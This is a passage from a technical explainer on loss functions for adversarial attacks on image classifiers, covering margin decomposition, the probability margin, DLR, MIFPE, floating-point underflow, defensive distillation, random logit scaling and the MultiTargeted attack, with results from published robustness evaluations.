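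In PGD, shrinking a perturbation that is already within the budget has no benefit. The attacker can stop at the first misclassified point, or remove the loss's cut-off and keep increasing the margin by which a wrong class's logit exceeds the true class's.

### When rivals take turns

A targeted attack has to raise the target class's logit above all the others. Of those other logits, the margin loss lowers only the highest, so another class may then take the lead, and the next step has to lower that one instead. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas et al., 2022) shows this on a CIFAR-10 image that Auto-PGD tried to move to class 7. Classes 8 and 9 alternated in the lead until the attack ran out of steps.

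They also counted how often the prediction switched to the same class before the attack succeeded or reached its limit of 100 steps. On one adversarially trained network, 226 of 512 images had at least one perturbation budget at which this happened ten times or more, and on another network, 265 of 512 did. These counts include attacks that eventually succeeded, so they measure how common the switching is rather than how many failures it causes.

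Untargeted attacks are less prone to this switching because they raise the wrong logit that is already highest. Suppose the logits are exactly linear in the pixels and there is no projection step. A step toward dog then leaves dog's logit at least as high relative to truck's as a step toward truck would. So if truck overtakes dog during a step toward dog, the next step, toward truck, cannot put dog back in the lead. Real logits are not linear, so the runner-up can still switch back and forth, especially when the steps are large.

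Lin and colleagues propose the minimal difference loss for targeted attacks. Apart from a tiny constant that handles ties, the attacker minimises

Σ_{j≠t} max(0, z_j − z_t)

The derivative of the minimal difference loss is 1 with respect to the logit of each class ahead of the target, and 0 for each class behind it. If the target for the unaltered cat picture is truck, minimizing the margin loss lowers only the cat logit relative to the truck logit, while minimizing the minimal difference loss lowers both the cat and dog logits. Once dog falls behind truck, it drops out of the sum, and the loss is the same as the margin loss until another class moves ahead of the target.

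Auto-PGD with this loss found on average 0.5% to 12.3% more adversarial examples than with other losses, depending on the dataset and network. These percentages are relative increases in the number of successes. Lin and colleagues tested seven CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks, all adversarially trained, with 100 steps per attack. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, the gain over the best older loss was 0.6% to 4.5%. If an attack succeeds on 4,600 of 10,000 images, a 4.5% gain adds about 200 images, or 2 percentage points.

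Attacks with the minimal difference loss and attacks with the margin loss each find some adversarial examples that the other misses. On one CIFAR-10 network, attacks found on average 363 adversarial examples per 10,000 attempts only with the minimal difference loss, and 86 only with the margin loss. For untargeted attacks, where only one wrong class has to overtake the true class, Lin and colleagues use the margin loss instead.

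### A runner-up out of reach

An untargeted margin attack can also keep pushing one wrong class when another would be easier to reach. In the cat picture, dog's logit is 1 below cat's and truck's is 2 below. Suppose that, within the budget, the attack can raise dog's logit relative to cat's by at most 0.95, but could raise truck's by 2.5. The attack starts by pushing dog and, unless truck overtakes dog on the way, just fails. An attack targeting truck would have succeeded. Cross-entropy gives truck some weight from the start, though not necessarily enough to change the outcome.

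*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence of how much the choice of class matters. It tested 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with a margin-based attack that follows the runner-up, then with a version that gives each class its own run. The second version lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.1 to 7.5 percentage points. It also used about ten times as many steps per image, so not all of the drop is due to the choice of class.

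### Imbalanced gradients

The margin's gradient, ∇z_r − ∇z_y, can be a poor guide for the attack even when the runner-up is the right class to target. Ma and colleagues call the gradients imbalanced when one of these two terms dominates the other and pushes the attack in a worse direction.

Their toy example has a single input number x and two classes. The classifier is correct at x = 0, and the attacker may move x by up to 2 either way. At x = 0, the wrong logit rises to the left, and the true logit falls more steeply to the right, so the sum of the two terms points right. The attack ends at x = 2, where the classifier is still correct. Following the wrong logit's term alone would have led to x = −2, where the classifier makes a mistake.

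The attack fails because the logits curve, so their slopes at x = 0 are a poor guide to their values at x = −2. The imbalance alone would not cause this failure. If both logits were straight lines, the larger term would give the right direction, and moving right would be the best choice. Cross-entropy fails in the same way, since with two classes its gradient has the same direction as the margin's.

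The two terms may conflict at some pixels of an image and agree at others. To measure the imbalance, Ma and colleagues split the pixels where the terms conflict into two groups by which term is larger. They add up the absolute values of the margin's gradient in each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. A ratio of 1 means the terms are balanced. They caution that the ratio does not predict how much an attack overstates robustness.

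A more direct test is to run PGD on each term alone. On a network with standard adversarial training, PGD was weaker with either term alone than with the full margin, as expected with half the information missing. On four other defended networks with much higher ratios, PGD worked better when it only raised the runner-up's logit than when it used the full margin.

One likely cause is label smoothing, a training technique that replaces the single correct label with a distribution that gives some probability to the wrong classes. This encourages the network to give all wrong classes similar logits, which tends to shrink their gradients. Ma and colleagues trained networks with and without it:

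| Training | Robust accuracy under PGD | Under Ma and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Standard, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing appeared to add almost 6 percentage points to the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network, but the stronger attack shows no gain.

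### Margin decomposition, stage by stage

Margin decomposition is the stronger attack in that table. It first follows the gradient of one of the margin's two terms, then the gradient of the full margin. A run of 100 steps goes as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. For the first 20 steps, use only one term. On even-numbered restarts, raise the runner-up's logit. On odd-numbered restarts, lower the true logit.
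3. During these steps, reduce the step size smoothly from twice the budget to zero.
4. Reset the step size to twice the budget and raise the full margin for the remaining 80 steps, again reducing the step size to zero.
5. Keep the point with the highest loss across all steps and restarts.

The single-term stage is meant to move the input to a point where the gradients are better balanced. The attack then uses the full margin to target misclassification directly, since raising z_r does not help if z_y rises just as fast.

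Ma and colleagues compared this attack with four others on their 17 networks, using a budget of 8/255. Its robust accuracy was lower than that of the best competing attack on every network, by 0.54 to 6.41 percentage points. The gap was more than 2 points on six networks. The table below shows four of those six, with TRADES for comparison. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks, was not among the four competitors and uses far more computation.

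| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 61.50% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 60.68% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| TRADES | 54.98% | 55.07% | 52.74% | 52.54% |

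Replacing cross-entropy with the margin made almost no difference on these networks, while margin decomposition lowered robust accuracy by more than 20 points on four of them. Running PGD with more restarts did not have the same effect. On 1,000 test images, 100 restarts of 400 steps each still left the adversarial interpolation network with 70.70% robust accuracy. The first four networks also showed none of the usual signs of gradient masking. For example, PGD beat FGSM, and testing 100,000 random points around each image found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

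It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the two terms. Margin decomposition starts with steps of 16/255, while the PGD runs in the table used steps of 0.8/255. Ma and colleagues found that larger initial steps help, but they did not report a run that used the full margin throughout with the step sizes of margin decomposition.

Their other tests on the adversarial interpolation network don't settle this. Omitting the full-margin stage raised robust accuracy from 45.07% to 45.72%, and reversing the order of the stages raised it to 47.08%. Robust accuracy under the reversed attack was still 26 percentage points lower than under PGD with cross-entropy, so the order of the stages explains little of the improvement.

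Imbalanced gradients can make a single PGD attack miss many adversarial examples, but combining several attacks can find most of them. AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, gave lower robust accuracy than margin decomposition on all 17 networks.

### The probability margin

The attacker can also compare the two classes after the softmax. The probability margin is

q = p_r − p_y

It has the same sign as the logit margin, so it also shows whether the attack has succeeded. But the remaining classes still affect its gradient. Raising z_j lowers the probability of every other class i at the rate p_i p_j. For a class j that is neither the runner-up nor the true class, this gives

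∂q/∂z_j = −p_r p_j + p_y p_j = p_j (p_y − p_r)

The other two derivatives also include the effect of a logit on its own class, because p_j rises with z_j at the rate p_j(1 − p_j):

- ∂q/∂z_r = p_r (1 − p_r + p_y)
- ∂q/∂z_y = −p_y (1 − p_y + p_r)

While the classifier is correct, the true class's probability p_y is larger than the runner-up's probability p_r, so the attack also raises the logits of the other wrong classes. This effect shrinks as p_r approaches p_y. When the two are equal, the effect is zero and the gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the logit margin. After misclassification, the attack lowers those other logits instead.

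The probability margin is therefore a compromise between cross-entropy and the logit margin. On the unaltered cat picture, it gives dog 90% of the class weight and truck 10%. In Liu and colleagues' failed attack, where the runner-up is close behind the true class, it gives the runner-up 82% of the weight, compared with 29% under cross-entropy.

In a related result, Xie and colleagues show that the gradient of the probability margin is p_y times the gradient of −log p_y plus p_r times the gradient of log p_r. The logit margin adds the same two gradients with equal weights. They infer that the probability margin is more effective because it combines the two adaptively. Experiments are needed to test that inference, since the formula only describes how the directions differ.

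The targeted version of this loss is essentially f2, which failed more than half the time in Carlini and Wagner's test. Its gradient is close to zero when one class has almost all the probability, which makes it hard for a search to balance loss against distance. Small gradients do not affect PGD with signed steps until they round to zero, so the poor result for f2 does not rule the loss out for PGD.

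### The probability margin attack

Xie and colleagues use this loss in the margin decomposition procedure and call the result the Probability Margin Attack. It either raises p_r or lowers p_y for the first 25 of 100 steps, then raises p_r − p_y for the remaining 75. They used a single restart, so the attack never alternated between the two single-term options. Splitting the same 100 steps over two or five restarts made the attack slightly weaker.

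They tested it on 29 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. The perturbation budget was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The table gives the robust accuracy of one highly ranked network for each dataset.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 73.98% | 48.19% | 59.47% |
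| PGD, logit margin | 71.94% | 43.90% | 59.31% |
| PGD, probability margin | 71.76% | 43.66% | 57.97% |
| Margin decomposition | 71.14% | 42.86% | 57.42% |
| Probability Margin Attack | 71.10% | 42.83% | 57.35% |
| AutoAttack | 71.10% | 42.68% | 57.26% |

The three PGD rows give the cleanest comparison of losses because they differ only in the loss. Of the three, the probability margin gave the lowest robust accuracy on all 29 networks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the logit margin achieved most of the improvement over cross-entropy. On ImageNet, the logit margin was slightly worse than cross-entropy on three of the 11 networks, while the probability margin lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.22 percentage points compared with the best older loss. This fits the idea that ignoring all but one wrong class weakens an attack more when there are a thousand classes, although the ImageNet networks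 also differ from the others in architecture and budget.

The relative weight of the two probabilities mattered little. Multiplying p_r by anything from 0.5 to 1.5 changed robust accuracy by less than 0.6 points on the six networks Xie and colleagues tested.

The choice between logits and probabilities also matters less within the two-stage procedure. The Probability Margin Attack beats margin decomposition by at most 0.55 points, and usually by much less. Its main advantage over AutoAttack is speed: it takes about 3% as long and comes within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's result.

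That speed allowed Xie and colleagues to attack five ImageNet networks on a million captioned pictures from the web. These pictures have no ImageNet labels, so an attack counted as successful if it changed the network's original prediction. By this measure, the networks withstood the Probability Margin Attack on less than 19% of the web pictures, compared with more than 59% of the ImageNet test images. The share for the web pictures was 3.56 to 11.86 points lower than under PGD with cross-entropy. AutoAttack was too slow for the full set, but on a random sample of 10,000 pictures it reduced the share by 0.1 to 0.8 points more than the Probability Margin Attack did on all five networks.

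## How the size of the logits distorts the gradient

Multiplying all the logits by a positive number changes the probabilities, and therefore the cross-entropy gradient, without changing the predicted class. An attack on cross-entropy can therefore succeed against one classifier and fail against another that predicts the same class for every image. Large logits make 1 − p_y so small that the computer may round the gradient to zero. With small logits, the gradient stays large, but the class weights spread almost evenly over the wrong classes, including those the attack has no chance of reaching.

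The table shows both effects on the unaltered cat picture, whose logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. The last three columns give the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each multiplied logit, computed in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Multiplier | Dog's class weight | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | −0.633 | 0.332 | 0.301 |
| 1 | 73% | −0.335 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
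| 10 | almost 100% | −4.5 × 10^−5 | 4.5 × 10^−5 | 2.1 × 10^−9 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 0 | 1.9 × 10^−22 | 3.7 × 10^−44 |
| 200 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The spreading gets worse with more classes. Suppose a classifier has a thousand classes, and the runner-up's logit is 1 higher than the logits of the other wrong classes, which are all equal. The runner-up then gets 0.3% of the class weight. Multiplying the logits by ten raises its share to 96%.

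### Tiny derivatives and zero derivatives

The smallest positive number that the 32-bit format can hold is about 1.4 × 10^−45. Anything much smaller becomes zero, which is called underflow. With a multiplier of 200, the cat logit is 400 and the dog logit is 200, so dog's probability is about e^−200, or 10^−87. The dog and truck probabilities both round to zero, and cat's rounds to 1. Each pixel's derivative is a sum of terms that are each multiplied by one of the zeros in the last row of the table, so the derivative is also zero.

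FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each derivative, so a derivative of 10^−22 moves its pixel by a full step, just as a derivative of 0.2 would. But when the derivatives are exactly zero, their signs are zero too, and, as Croce and Hein point out, the attacker no longer gets a useful direction. PGD then stays at its random starting point for the whole run.

In the row for a multiplier of 50, the attack still raises the dog logit but no longer lowers the cat logit. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 6 × 10^−8 apart, so cat's probability rounds to exactly 1 and the derivative for its logit, p_y − 1, becomes zero. The derivative for the dog logit stays nonzero because floating-point numbers are much closer together near zero. The cat derivative starts rounding to zero when the gap between the top two logits is about 17.

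All the logit derivatives become zero at a larger gap. Yu and Xu give this gap as 103.28 in 32-bit arithmetic, 16.64 in 16-bit and 744.44 in 64-bit in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023). Pixel derivatives can reach zero at a somewhat smaller gap, because the backward pass multiplies the tiny logit derivatives by the network's weights.

This gap varies widely between defended networks. Yu and Xu plotted it for three CIFAR-10 networks. It stayed below 1 for a network trained with hypersphere embedding and below about 10 for a TRADES network, but reached the thousands on most images for a network defended with neural level sets. Underflow can therefore explain a failed attack on the third network but not on the first two, and switching to 64-bit arithmetic would not fix most attacks on the third.

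### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, an early defence that Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, enlarged the logits as a side effect of its training. It uses a softmax that divides every logit by a temperature T before exponentiating.

1. Train a first network with a high temperature, for example 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for the training images.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities instead of the usual labels, at the same temperature.
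4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The second network has to learn logits about 100 times as large as usual to produce confident probabilities after the division by 100. Step 4 removes the division, but the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner measured an average logit size of 5.8 in a network without distillation and 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100. In most cases, the wrong-class probabilities and the gradient were so small that they rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

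Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation cut the success rate of their attack on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use the logit margin and so bypass the softmax, later succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation. The two also noted that an attacker could keep cross-entropy by dividing the logits by T again. The distilled network still had adversarial examples close to the original images, but its large logits made them hard to find for attacks that used the probabilities.

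### The rescaling experiment

Croce and Hein divided the logits of Atzmon and colleagues' 2019 neural level sets network by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, then ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy with a budget of 0.031 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Without the division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Division alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy, although it did not change the network's decisions.

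Cross-entropy fails badly as an attack loss on this network, which correctly labels 81.30% of the unaltered images in the whole test set. Croce and Hein used cross-entropy in seven versions of PGD and Auto-PGD, with different step sizes and five restarts each. All seven left robust accuracy at 78.94%, which suggests that the steps did nothing and the random starting points caused all the additional errors. With the margin loss, the same methods lowered robust accuracy to about 40%.

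### The difference of logits ratio

The margin avoids the softmax, but its size still grows with the logits. Croce and Hein note that an extreme enough rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. They therefore proposed a loss that, like the predicted class, depends on neither the scale of the logits nor a shift in all of them. It is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

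Here π1 is the class with the highest logit and π3 the class with the third highest, when the true class is included in the ranking. The numerator, including its minus sign, is the margin. The denominator is positive unless the top three logits tie, so DLR is positive exactly when the classifier makes a mistake.

Adding a constant to every logit leaves both differences unchanged. Multiplying every logit by a positive number multiplies both differences by that number, which cancels in the ratio. On the unaltered cat picture, DLR is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. With the logits multiplied by 200, it is −200/400, still −0.5.

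In Liu and colleagues' comparison of two attacks on one CIFAR-10 image, the DLR loss is about −0.36 for the failed attack and 0.13 for the successful one. Unlike cross-entropy, DLR is higher for the successful attack at every logit scale.

The formula has four terms but uses at most three different logits, because the highest logit always belongs to either the true class or the runner-up. It needs at least three classes because it uses the third-highest logit. A targeted version replaces the runner-up with a chosen class and adds the fourth-highest logit to the denominator.

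Croce and Hein argue that the denominator favours points where the top two classes are close together and the third is far behind, which biases the attack towards changing the decision. This is only partly an advantage, because DLR, like cross-entropy, can rise without the input getting any closer to misclassification. For example, if truck's logit falls from 0 to −2 while cat and dog stay at 2 and 1, DLR rises from −0.5 to −0.25, but the margin stays at −1.

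This can waste much of the gradient. On the cat picture, the derivatives are 0.5 for dog, −0.25 for cat and −0.25 for truck, so the attack lowers the truck logit with the same weight as the cat logit. If the runner-up and the third class have nearly equal logits, the derivative for the true class is close to zero, and the attack mostly pushes the logits of two wrong classes apart.

Scale invariance also matters less for PGD than it may seem, because multiplying the logits by a constant rescales the margin's gradient, and the signed step uses only the gradient's sign. On the neural level sets network, whose huge logits ought to favour DLR, Auto-PGD was stronger with the margin, leaving about 40% robust accuracy compared with about 44% for DLR. DLR was also sensitive to the step size on this network. Plain PGD with DLR left 57.45% robust accuracy with small steps and 44.62% with steps twenty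 times as large.

Still, DLR fails less severely than the margin loss. On the defended networks that Croce and Hein attacked under an L-infinity budget, the margin loss was at most 5 percentage points stronger than DLR and as much as 21 points weaker.

### Rescaling the logits, then using cross-entropy

Yu and Xu keep cross-entropy and repair the scale instead. At each step, their loss divides all the logits by the gap between the highest and second-highest, and then applies the softmax:

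MIFPE(x, y) = cross-entropy(T · z / Δ, y), where Δ = z_π1 − z_π2

MIFPE stands for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". T is a constant set to around 1. The attacker treats Δ as a fixed number when computing the gradient, so dividing by it only changes the scale. If the attacker also differentiated Δ, its gradient would change the direction of the attack.

With T = 1, MIFPE makes the true class's logit exactly 1 higher than the runner-up's while the classifier is correct. The true class's probability is then at most 73%, so 1 − p_y is at least 27% and cannot underflow. On the cat picture, the gap is already 1, so MIFPE is the same as cross-entropy.

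The division also changes which classes guide the attack. In Liu and colleagues' failed attack, the gap is 0.402, so dividing by it multiplies the logits by about 2.5 and raises the runner-up's class weight from 29% to about 63%. The gradient was far from underflow, so the division changes the attack's direction rather than fixing a numerical problem.

A wrong class that trails the runner-up by as much as the runner-up trails the true class gets e^−1, or 37%, of the runner-up's weight. A class that trails by ten times as much gets almost none. As the attack narrows the gap between the runner-up and the true class, the same distances between wrong classes become larger relative to that gap, and the weight moves to the runner-up. MIFPE can therefore start with a mixture of wrong classes and finish close to the margin loss, whatever the original scale of the logits.

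### How well the rescaling works

Yu and Xu compared the losses on 40 defended networks, using PGD with 100 steps, momentum and a shrinking step size. MIFPE gave the lowest robust accuracy on all 40, though on some the difference was only 0.01 points. The table shows five of these networks. The last column gives the lowest figure on the RobustBench leaderboard, from ensembles that use at least 4,900 steps.

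| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | Best ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
| Hypersphere embedding, CIFAR-10 | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Fast adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
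| Adversarial training, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.16% | 32.24% | 32.80% | 29.60% | 29.22% |

On the neural level sets network, avoiding underflow is all that matters, and the margin does this as well as MIFPE does. In the other four rows, MIFPE beats the margin by 0.7 to 2.6 points. On the last two networks, even plain cross-entropy is slightly stronger than the margin. Putting all the weight on the runner-up from the start evidently weakens the attack, and MIFPE reduces this effect by keeping some weight on other classes until the gap closes. DLR is weaker than the margin in every row.

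MIFPE can also replace the loss in other attacks. On the neural level sets network, it lowered robust accuracy from 79.83% to 49.76% under FGSM and from 40.22% to 39.89% under AutoAttack. (Yu and Xu's caption labels the network TRADES, but the figures match neural level sets.) The benefit does not depend on momentum or the step schedule. With plain PGD on the TRADES network, robust accuracy was 53.42% with MIFPE, 54.23% with the margin loss and 55.46% with cross-entropy.

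### Rounding errors or class weights?

Yu and Xu attribute most of this improvement to smaller rounding errors. They argue that computed gradients contain small rounding errors even without underflow, and that these errors, relative to the gradient, are smallest when T is about 1 and grow again as T approaches zero. They ran PGD on the TRADES network at many fixed values of T and found that the attack was strongest where their calculated error was lowest.

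Yu and Xu's own experiment gives reason to doubt that rounding errors weaken the attack. They repeated it in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Going from 16 to 64 bits makes rounding errors trillions of times smaller, so it should have removed any weakness those errors caused. But the strength of the attack varied with T in a similar way at all three precisions, and only the threshold for underflow moved. Yu and Xu conclude that higher precision doesn't solve the problem. A simpler reading is that rounding was not the problem below the threshold, and that T matters because it sets the class weights.

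Class weights could also explain why cross-entropy attacks do so badly against the hypersphere embedding network. The gaps between its top two logits are below 1, far too small to cause underflow, but logits that small probably spread the weight over many wrong classes. Yu and Xu also tracked the true class's logit minus the largest wrong-class logit during attacks on the TRADES network. With cross-entropy, this difference quickly fell close to zero but stayed positive, while with MIFPE it went below zero. They attribute the stall to rounding near the decision boundary, but giving too much weight to other classes could also cause it.

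In another experiment, they varied how many logits took part in the attack by enlarging the logits until the lowest ones underflowed, which left between three and ten in the gradient. The attack grew stronger as more logits took part, and they take this as evidence that losses such as the margin and DLR are weaker because they discard logits. But keeping fewer logits required a larger multiplier, which also concentrated the weight on the runner-up among those that remained, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of logits from that of their scale.

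### Deriving the scaling factor

Yu and Xu chose T = 1 from experiments. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, tried to derive the best value. They assume that rounding adds an error of at most a fixed size, 2^−23 in 32-bit arithmetic, and look for the scale at which the useful part of the gradient is largest compared with it. For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, this means maximising

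g = c · (1 − p_π1)

where c = t/Δ is the multiplier and p_π1 is the top class's probability after the multiplication. If c is very small, g is small because of the first factor. If c is very large, the second factor is almost zero. The best value of t lies in between and satisfies

t* = Δ · B(B − 1) / (−S)

Here B is the sum of exp(c(z_j − z_π1)) over all classes, and S is the same sum with each term multiplied by z_j − z_π1. B and S both contain c and therefore change with t, so the attacker has to solve the equation numerically, even though Yu and colleagues call the condition behind it linear in t. Their attack, T-MIFPE, recomputes t* at every step and uses different conditions for targeted attacks and for inputs that are already misclassified.

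The resulting t* is usually not far from the original choice. It is about 1.28 with two classes and about 1.14 for the cat picture, where it raises dog's class weight from 73% to 76%. It can be larger when many wrong classes have equal logits, reaching 2.10 when all nine wrong classes of a ten-class network do, but in that case the scale does not affect the class weights.

The assumption of a fixed error is also questionable, because floating-point numbers keep about the same number of significant digits as they shrink, until they approach underflow. Subtracting p_y from 1 does lose digits, but when the gap is 5, 1 − p_y is still around 0.007 or more, so an error of 10^−7 changes it by less than one part in 50,000. That seems unlikely to change the sign of many pixel derivatives.

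The two versions performed similarly in the experiments. On 30 defended networks, T-MIFPE lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.19 points more than MIFPE did, and on both ImageNet networks it was weaker, by 0.02 and 0.08 points. The largest gain was on a CIFAR-10 network, where robust accuracy fell from 47.24% to 47.05%, but an ensemble of attacks lowered it to 39.76%. Most of that gap was unrelated to the choice of T. Yu and colleagues claim that T-MIFPE improves on GAMA-PGD, another 100-step attack, on every network, but in their table GAMA-PGD is stronger on four of the 30.

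### Random logit scaling as a defence

A defender can also change the logit scale on purpose. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) proposes multiplying the logits by a random number m, drawn anew for each query from a uniform distribution over a range such as 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. Because m is positive, the predicted class and the accuracy on unaltered images stay the same.

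The defence targets black-box attackers who see the classifier's scores but cannot compute a gradient, so they compare the scores of two nearby inputs. Some use the difference to estimate the gradient, while others try random changes and keep those that improve the margin. If m varies between queries, the comparison can mislead them. Suppose the attacker queries the cat picture when m is 5 and sees a margin of −5. A change to the picture then raises the cat logit from 2 to 2.1, which worsens the true margin from −1 to −1.1. If m is 2 for that query, the attacker sees the margin rise to −2.2 and keeps the change.

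The table gives the success rates of five attacks on undefended networks and on the same networks with m between 0.5 and 1,000. The attacks had an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, random scaling | ImageNet, no defence | ImageNet, random scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.48% | 73.03% | 99.34% | 56.88% |
| Bandit | 100% | 1.56% | 99.6% | 27.54% |
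| Square | 100% | 43.05% | 100% | 48.52% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 17.85% | 100% | 21.41% |
| ZO-signSGD | 94.56% | 65.36% | 79.18% | 48.47% |

A sixth attack, BruSLe, changes only a few pixels but may change them a lot. When it was allowed to change 10 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, random scaling cut its success rate from 99.07% to 54.05%.

The defence makes the classifier's confidence less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the average difference between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7% to about 4.5% with the wider range. Random scaling also does little against attackers who use only the predicted label, since it never changes that label. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough repeated queries could average out the randomness. When they tested this with the Square attack and the wider range, the attack's success rate was 36.34% with one query per input, 42.53% with ten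 and 73.24% with a hundred.

None of these tests uses a scale-invariant loss. The paper's objectives are plain margins, and Dashtbani and colleagues try only averaging as a countermeasure to their own defence. But they assume that the attacker receives the scaled logits, so m cancels out of DLR. In the example above, DLR is −0.5 for the original picture and −0.52 for the altered one, whatever the two values of m, so the attacker correctly rejects the change after a single query.

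If the service returns only probabilities, the attacker can take their logarithms, which equal the scaled logits apart from a constant shift that DLR also ignores. This fails when m is so large that the wrong-class probabilities round to zero, but the attacker can repeat the query until they get a smaller m. DLR may work less well than the true margin for some of these attacks, so they could still succeed less often against the defence than against an undefended network.

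## Attacking each wrong class in turn

An attacker who doesn't know which wrong class is easiest to reach can try them all. Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack does this by picking a different wrong class t at each restart and maximising z_t − z_y. The gradient with respect to the pixels is ∇z_t − ∇z_y, so t is the only wrong class that contributes to it during that run, even when another wrong class has a higher logit.

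MultiTargeted is still an untargeted attack. On the cat picture, one run raises the dog logit relative to the cat logit, and another raises the truck logit relative to the cat logit. The truck run also succeeds if dog ends up with the highest logit. Because the run doesn't have to raise the truck logit above the dog logit, it avoids the switching between rival classes that Lin and colleagues found in targeted attacks.

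### Starting on the wrong side

Gowal and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a linear classifier that has one input number and three classes. The true class is class 0. Within the budget, class 1 can never overtake it, but class 2 can. The following differences, in which the perturbation δ lies between −1 and 1, fit their description:

- z_1 − z_0 = −1 + 0.5δ
- z_2 − z_0 = −1 − 1.5δ

The first difference is highest at δ = 1, where it is −0.5 and the classifier is still correct. The second is highest at δ = −1, where it is 0.5 and the classifier is wrong. The margin is the larger of the two, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at δ = 0.

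An attack on the margin climbs whichever side of the V it starts on. Half of the random starting points lead to δ = 1, where the attack fails, so at least one of two restarts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5², or 75%. MultiTargeted uses one restart for each of the two wrong classes. The run on class 2 moves left from any starting point, so the attack always succeeds. In a more extreme version of the example, the side that leads to class 2 covers much less of the budget, so two restarts with the margin loss find an adversarial example only 25% of the time.

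Cross-entropy does better than the margin on these numbers. Its lowest point is at δ ≈ 0.55 because class 2's logit changes faster, which gives it more influence on the combined gradient. Only 23% of starting points lead the wrong way, so at least one of two restarts succeeds about 95% of the time. Multiplying all the logits by a large number moves the lowest point back towards zero and removes the advantage.

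### The theorem for linear classifiers

The V shape is one case of a general problem. If the logits are linear in the pixels, the margin and the cross-entropy are both convex functions of the input. A convex function can have several peaks at the edge of the budget, and gradient ascent from a random start may end at one that isn't the highest. Each difference z_t − z_y is linear, so it rises in the same direction everywhere and, over a convex region such as an L-infinity or L2 budget, has no lower peak where gradient ascent could get stuck.

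Gowal and colleagues use this to prove that MultiTargeted always finds an optimal attack on a linear classifier if it has at least K − 1 restarts.

1. Take the permitted point where the margin is largest, and let t be the runner-up there.
2. No other permitted point can have a larger z_t − z_y, because the margin there would be larger too.
3. The run on class t therefore reaches a point with this largest margin, whatever its starting point.

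The classifier only has to be linear within the budget around the image. The result holds only when the margin is the measure of an optimal attack, although the theorem's wording also covers cross-entropy. On the linear classifier of Robey and colleagues, the point with the highest cross-entropy is still correctly classified, and MultiTargeted instead ends at one of the two misclassified points, which an attacker would prefer.

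Gowal and colleagues repeated the one-dimensional example a million times with random weights and biases to see how often the wrong peak matters. When an adversarial example existed, ordinary PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time, compared with 100% for MultiTargeted.

PGD failed only on classifiers where just one wrong class could overtake the true one, and its success rate on those was 92.39%. It never failed when both wrong classes could, because reaching either end of the budget is enough if they overtake the true class at opposite ends, and if they do so at the same end, both differences rise towards it and so does the margin. With more classes, PGD again did worse when fewer of them could overtake the true class. Gowal and colleagues point out that a good classifier has few such classes, so the margin loss is least reliable on the classifiers for which careful evaluation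 matters most.

### MultiTargeted on image classifiers

The table compares MultiTargeted with ordinary PGD on three adversarially trained networks. Each attack used 180,000 gradient computations per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 million on MNIST. The last column counts an image as robust only if it withstood PGD, MultiTargeted and a combination of the two.

| Network | Budget | PGD | MultiTargeted | All attacks |
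|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |

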